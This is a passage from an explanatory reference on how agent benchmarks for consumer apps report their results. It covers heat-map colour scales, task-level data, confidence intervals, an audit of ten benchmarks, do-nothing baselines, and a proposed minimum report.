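The same would happen with the WhatsApp results in AppSim-Bench. The 19 agents passed between one and five of the 40 tasks, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed four, would be coloured three-quarters of the way from red to green. If the colour scale covered only the four leading models, it would be red. In both cases, readers could not tell from the colour that it failed 36 of the 40 tasks.

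Relative colours make small differences between models easier to see. On a fixed scale from 0% to 100%, every model would be red on WhatsApp. A fixed scale is useful for deciding whether to use an agent for an app, while a relative scale helps readers who have already decided to use one choose the best model. A table with relative colours should show the score in each cell, along with the range of scores and number of tasks for each app.

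The AutomationBench-AA heat map also uses a different measure from the headline score. The headline score is the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without violating the task's guardrails, which are limits on what it may do. The heat map counts completed objectives regardless of violations. Gemini 4 Neon, at its highest reasoning setting, leads the headline ranking with 79.3%. It scores about 94% on completed objectives, where Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first. A model with a green cell may therefore have violated guardrails while completing objectives, and the heat map does not show on which apps that happened.

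### From a score to the tasks behind it

Garg's *Introducing REAL Bench* describes results pages where clicking on a model opens its results by website and by type of problem. Clicking on a website, such as the replica called TopWork, lists its tasks and whether the model passed each one. A reader who sees a low score can therefore find out which tasks the model failed, which a table of averages doesn't show.

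These pages make it harder to compare models, because each path through them starts with a single model. REAL also has only about ten tasks per site. A model that passes five of ten has a confidence interval from 24% to 76%, and the detail a page gives about each task doesn't narrow it.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* holds 92.1 million individual results from 270 benchmarks. Its benchmark pages show the results in grids with a row for each system and a column for each task, so readers can compare systems side by side. Each cell shows a pass, a fail or a missing result.

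Missing cells can distort a ranking. Suppose Model A attempts only ten easy tasks and passes eight, while Model B passes nine of the same ten and two of ten hard tasks. Model A's average is 80% and Model B's is 55%, although Model B did better on the tasks they share. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both systems attempted. This problem may affect the grid for REAL, the benchmark by Garg and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest average there, 0.7473, which does not correspond to a whole number of passes out of the grid's 233 tasks or the original 112, so if the model attempted each task once, it must have attempted some other set.

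The grid for REAL lists 44 systems, while the data bank's catalogue lists 33 for the same benchmark. Anyone quoting a ranking from such a database should therefore give the date of the copy used.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* page has complete results for three agents on all 116 tasks. AutoDevice passed 110, DroidRun 106 and FinalRun 89. The page's heat map shows only nine of the tasks, chosen evenly across the range of difficulty, so it can't be used to see how an agent did on any one app.

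Readers can group the complete results by app, because most task names include one. For example, a reader could collect the tasks whose names begin with "SimpleCalendar" and calculate a calendar score. But a name can leave out an app that the task uses. "MarkorTranscribeVideo" requires the agent to watch a video in the VLC player and use Markor, a note-taking app, to write down what the video shows. All three agents failed this task, and grouping by name would count those failures against Markor alone.

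### What task-level results make possible

A reader who wants to weight each app differently needs only the application scores. With task-level results, the reader can also weight tasks differently within an app. For example, someone who only reorders familiar meals could ignore tasks that involve searching for a new restaurant.

A list of which tasks each model passed also makes paired tests possible. For the Bilibili gap, such a list would give a single p-value instead of a range of possible ones.

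Grouping a test's questions in new ways can reveal that the test measures something unexpected. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a test of basic deduction in which a model reads facts about animals and works out which animal another one fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models passed them, the groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". Some models apparently favoured certain animals instead of reasoning from the facts. The same method could show whether failures on shopping tasks cluster by app or by something else, such as the length of a list.

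If a benchmark keeps the result of every check within a task, readers can also apply a different definition of success without paying for new runs. Running five models on six benchmarks cost Krsteski and colleagues about $10,000. They collected the results of individual checks from 30 benchmarks, including a set of 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each, where an agent must pass every check to succeed. They found that this kind of rule can produce a success rate near zero even when agents pass many of the checks.

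### What an audit of ten benchmarks found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against 13 criteria for good reporting. None met all of them. Their detailed assessments give these totals for six of the criteria:

| Reporting practice | Benchmarks that met it, of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least part of the benchmark is public | 10 |
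| The evaluation harness is public | 9 |
| The report discusses how unavoidable flaws could affect results | 6 |
| The report includes a human or other non-AI baseline | 6 |
| The report gives intervals or another measure of statistical significance | 1 |
| The report includes the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

The exception on statistics was MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The exception on trivial agents was GAIA, a test of general assistants.

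The score of a do-nothing agent is especially useful for comparing apps. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail ones. This is because some requests are impossible, such as changing an unchangeable ticket, and for these an unchanged database counts as success. A model could therefore score higher on airline tasks than on retail ones without being better at them. One GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, below the do-nothing agent's 38%.

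The audit also found a fault that affected one application much more than others. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the websites they used had changed. This lowered one agent's Chrome score by 28 percentage points. A report should therefore give the test date as well as the task version.

Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that major AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards, so newer ones may do better. However, AppSim-Bench, from September 2026, still gives no intervals for its scores, which is the most common omission. None of the 13 criteria requires results by app, the number of tasks per app or the weighting rule, so a benchmark could meet them all while reporting only a suite average and its interval.

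### The costs of fuller reports

Fuller reports are harder to read. AppSim-Bench has 323 application scores (19 agents on 17 apps), and adding the lower and upper ends of an interval to each score would bring the total to 969 numbers. A short table for the leading models, with the rest in a separate file, would keep the main results readable.

Application scores also give companies more results to quote selectively. Doubao Seed 1.8 passed 32% of the AppSim-Bench tasks and came seventh overall, but it tied for first on Uber Eats. Its maker could truthfully call it the joint best agent for that app. Companies could make a similar claim about six of the 19 agents on at least one app. Publishing only the suite average would prevent this, but would also withhold the application scores from people who need them. Printing "16 of 34 tasks, tied with two other models" beside the score would make the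 claim less impressive.

The most serious drawback is that developers may tune their agents to the named apps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on benchmarks, warns that developers have every incentive to optimise for an influential benchmark instead of the broader ability it represents. Garg promotes the REAL replicas for training agents as well as testing them, and argues that an agent that can do a task on a replica should be able to do it on the real site. That is less certain for an agent trained on the replica, because the agent may have learned details that the real site does not share.

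Tuning can benefit users if it improves the agent on the real app. Test developers can hide the tasks to keep the test informative. Artificial Analysis keeps its task set private and publishes only examples, so outsiders cannot check the rest for faulty tasks. The 2026 paper on item-level data suggests compromises, including held-out tasks, access for verified researchers and release after a fixed delay. Developers could also publish each result with an anonymous task number and an app label, which would allow paired tests and reweighting by app while keeping the instructions secret.

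### A minimum report

A useful report of application results needs six things, because each supports a step that a reader cannot take without it:

| Item | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks per app | Convert percentages into passes and see how much one task matters |
| Intervals for scores and for important gaps | Judge whether a difference could be chance |
| Weighting rule | Reproduce the suite average and try other weights |
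| Cross-app rule | Know whether a failure in one app can lower another app's score |
| Harness, with its settings and the test date | Know which agent took the test, and repeat it |
| Task-level results | Run paired tests, regroup tasks and look for faulty ones |

If a team can add only one item, it should probably add the task-level results. Readers can calculate intervals from them and, if they are labeled by app, count the tasks per app. The team would still need to describe the harness, because readers could not tell from passes and failures alone why Claude Opus 4.6's iOSWorld score nearly doubled when the model also received the element tree.

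None of the main consumer-app benchmarks in this reference clearly meets the whole standard:

| Benchmark | Strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AppSim-Bench | Task counts, weighting rule, prompts and scores for 19 agents on every app | No intervals for scores, and no task-level results in the paper |
| REAL | Public harness and task-level results | About ten tasks per site, and public averages that cover different sets of tasks |
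| WebStep | 180 tasks on each site | No results by template, which readers need for reliable intervals |
| AnyAppBench | The same goals across 52 apps, with an interval for the average loss | Two tables that disagree about which clock app is the original |
| iOSWorld | Results with and without the list of screen elements | An app table that counts cross-app tasks several times |
| WebArena-Pro | A separate column for cross-app tasks | Comparisons by domain instead of by app |

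AppSim-Bench could fill most of the gap in its reporting with little effort. Anyone can calculate approximate intervals from its task counts, and the missing task-level results would fit in a file of 10,583 passes and failures. Feng and colleagues must already have these results, because they report how many agents solved each task.
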